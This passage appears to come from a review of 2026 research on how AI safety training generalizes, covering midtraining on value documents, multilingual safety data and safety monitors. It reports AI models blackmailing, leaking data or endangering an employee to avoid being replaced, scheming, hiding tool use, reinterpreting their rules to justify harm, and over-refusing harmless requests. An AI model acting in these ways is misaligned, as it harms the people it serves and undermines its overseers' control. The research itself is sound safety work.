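They then tried to change the habits themselves by training a model that had only been pretrained on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acts well, followed by ordinary chat data. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail or situations like the honeypots. Training on a much larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

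Misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not trained on the documents. This counts against the first two explanations, because if reinforcement learning had caused the misconduct, more of it should have made the misconduct worse. The evidence from the stories is less decisive, because they could reduce misconduct by teaching good behaviour directly, whatever had caused the misconduct.

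The hypothesis could explain why safety and capability might respond differently to the same gap. Pretraining data contains a lot of competent writing, programming and planning, so a model that falls back on it can still carry out a task. The data also contains many examples of good conduct, but many of AIs that lie and resist shutdown as well. Under this account, broader safety training reduces the number of situations in which the model has to fall back on pretraining, and better pretraining documents improve what it falls back on.

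### Explaining the rules first

Model spec midtraining, the method of Li and colleagues, combines the two approaches by training a model on documents about its intended values before training it on examples of good behaviour. The researchers first showed why the documents matter with preferences about cheese. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might have learned to prefer affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses, since the examples fit all three. The model went on to favour cheaper art and transport when the documents attributed its preferences to affordability, and expressed more pro-American political opinions when they attributed them to loyalty to America.

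They then tried the method on misconduct by agents. Each example of good behaviour consisted of one question and one answer. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could leak company data or put an employee in danger to prevent the replacement. The table shows how often it misbehaved.

| Model | Before | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
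|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a given level of safety, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. In one case, when the researchers increased the number of conversations to 80,000 and included written reasoning, Qwen3 behaved almost as well without the documents as with them. By then, both versions were so close to zero misconduct that the test could no longer distinguish them.

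Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with widening their coverage. They wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed rules. The last two were the same length, and every model trained on the same number of tokens. Adding either the explanations or the detailed rules reduced misconduct.

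Explanations helped more with one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 20% with the plain rules to 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%. Wider coverage of the rules therefore reduced the fault, but teaching the models what the rules were for reduced it more.

### How easily the lesson gives way

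*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how robust such lessons are. The models had to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both principles led to the same choice.

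When the principles later conflicted, a model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the assignments (2%) changed so that the cheapest crew won even though the charter favoured another, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The same change in the opposite direction cut the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

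In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough to teach most agents the intended goal. Here, the same small share of distinguishing situations was enough to replace it. A few examples that distinguish two goals can outweigh far more data that does not, whether or not the developer meant to include them. The two models given text about the charter also looked alike in ordinary conversation. They showed about equal knowledge of its rules and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

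Baines and colleagues also tested how well models follow rules they have read about in documents but never seen applied in the final training. The final training included examples of five of the charter's seven rules, and models learned those five fully with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked examples.

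A similar experiment suggests that this weakness is not limited to safety. It used coding conventions from an invented programming language, "Python 4", which have no ethical content, and models failed to extend their training in much the same way. They learned the four conventions shown in the final training examples, but followed the four that appeared only in the documents less often as that training went on. Most of these experiments used a single training run for each setting, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

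Training on documents also had little effect on the results of the agent tests in OpenAI's study, which included some of the Apollo tests for scheming, even though the model was trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which an AI made good choices. Models trained on documents about good choices, bad choices or neither scored similarly on science questions and programming problems, so a difference in general skill was not masking a difference in safety.

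Differences in training may explain some of the apparent conflict between this result and Li and colleagues'. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after training on the documents, and Li and colleagues had found that documents worked poorly without later examples of good behaviour. OpenAI's documents also described what AIs did in particular scenarios, while Li and colleagues' discussed a specification and the reasons for it. But the two studies used different models and tests, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

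### Safety data in 44 languages

Language offers a clearer kind of breadth, because researchers can count the languages in training and test on others. The main obstacle is producing the data, since a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, get round this with templates:

1. A model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance.
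2. It translates the remaining text, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the blanks in the new language with harmful terms, with local names such as those of extremist groups, or with harmless terms.

The harmless versions are matched with harmful ones so that a model can learn where to stop refusing. The method turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. A fifth of the original requests, along with all the prompts derived from them, were held back for testing. Most of this growth is in number and language, because every prompt comes from one of the 2,500 requests. Adding more paraphrases or more ways to fill each blank eventually added little diversity.

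The researchers trained four finished models on a mixture of these data and general instructions, first by imitation and then by teaching each model to prefer the better of its own answers. They tested safety on versions of 200 separate requests in 60 languages. The table shows the results before and after both stages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
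|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Safety improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included. This is good evidence that safety training can generalize beyond its training data. However, the comparison is between models before and after training, so it cannot separate the effect of using 44 languages from that of having more safety data. The earlier work on toxic text found that English safety training can also carry over to other languages.

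The two Apertus models became safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so their safety gains cannot come from refusing everything. Olmo 3, however, refused about seven times as many harmless requests after training as before. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in school mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instructions in the mixture may have caused the loss, in which case it is not an inherent effect of safety training. The mathematics test is in English, so it measures how much skill the models lost in training, but not whether mathematical skill carries over to a rare language as well as refusal does.

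### Recognizing failures of an unfamiliar kind

Training on more varied examples does not always help with a new kind of misconduct. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on safety classifiers, which are models that read a conversation and judge whether it is unsafe. Its datasets covered seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, flattery, scheming and lying about tool use.

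A classifier trained on six kinds of failure might do well on a seventh only because one of the six resembles it. The researchers therefore compared two setups. In one, they trained six separate classifiers, each on a different kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. In the other, they trained a single classifier on all six kinds. If the single classifier catches more, it must have gained something from seeing the different kinds together.

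These are the shares of unseen failures caught with Gemma 2 2B, one of the smaller models tested.

| Unseen failure | Any of six separate classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 36.1% | 70.2% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.7% | 42.7% |
| Lying about missing tools | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.3% |

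Combining the data nearly doubled the detection of scheming and tripled the detection of hidden tool use, but did not help with the other kinds. The larger Gemma 2 9B also made big gains on those two kinds and had similar results on most of the rest.

The apparent losses on flattery and missing tools may not be real. Feng and colleagues set each classifier so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Six classifiers can make different mistakes, so together they may wrongly flag up to 6%, which gives them an advantage over the single classifier. Even allowing for this, the single classifier could not usefully detect insecure code after learning six other kinds of failure. These results also do not show how variety would affect a model's own behaviour, because a classifier only has to recognize misconduct.

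### Good behaviour that depends on a label

Training can even make behaviour worse outside the situations it covers. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how, using a small model trained to respond to multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model acted as each character about half the time.

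They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but it fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B. The model kept its ability to answer them, but training had made it choose Alice almost every time, because Alice earned the reward, and Alice refuses questions labelled B.

Training on more labels did not solve the problem. In a version with six labels, the model had learned twenty characters, each of which answered questions with a different set of three labels and refused the rest. Reinforcement learning on three of the labels selected the one character that answered all three, and accuracy on questions with the other three labels fell to zero.

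Barzdukas and colleagues put these characters into the model on purpose, and they describe the set-up as artificial. Their experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary models. They also labelled the questions by year to test whether regular updates on recent tasks would prevent the failure. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 questions improved the answers for each of those years, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027.
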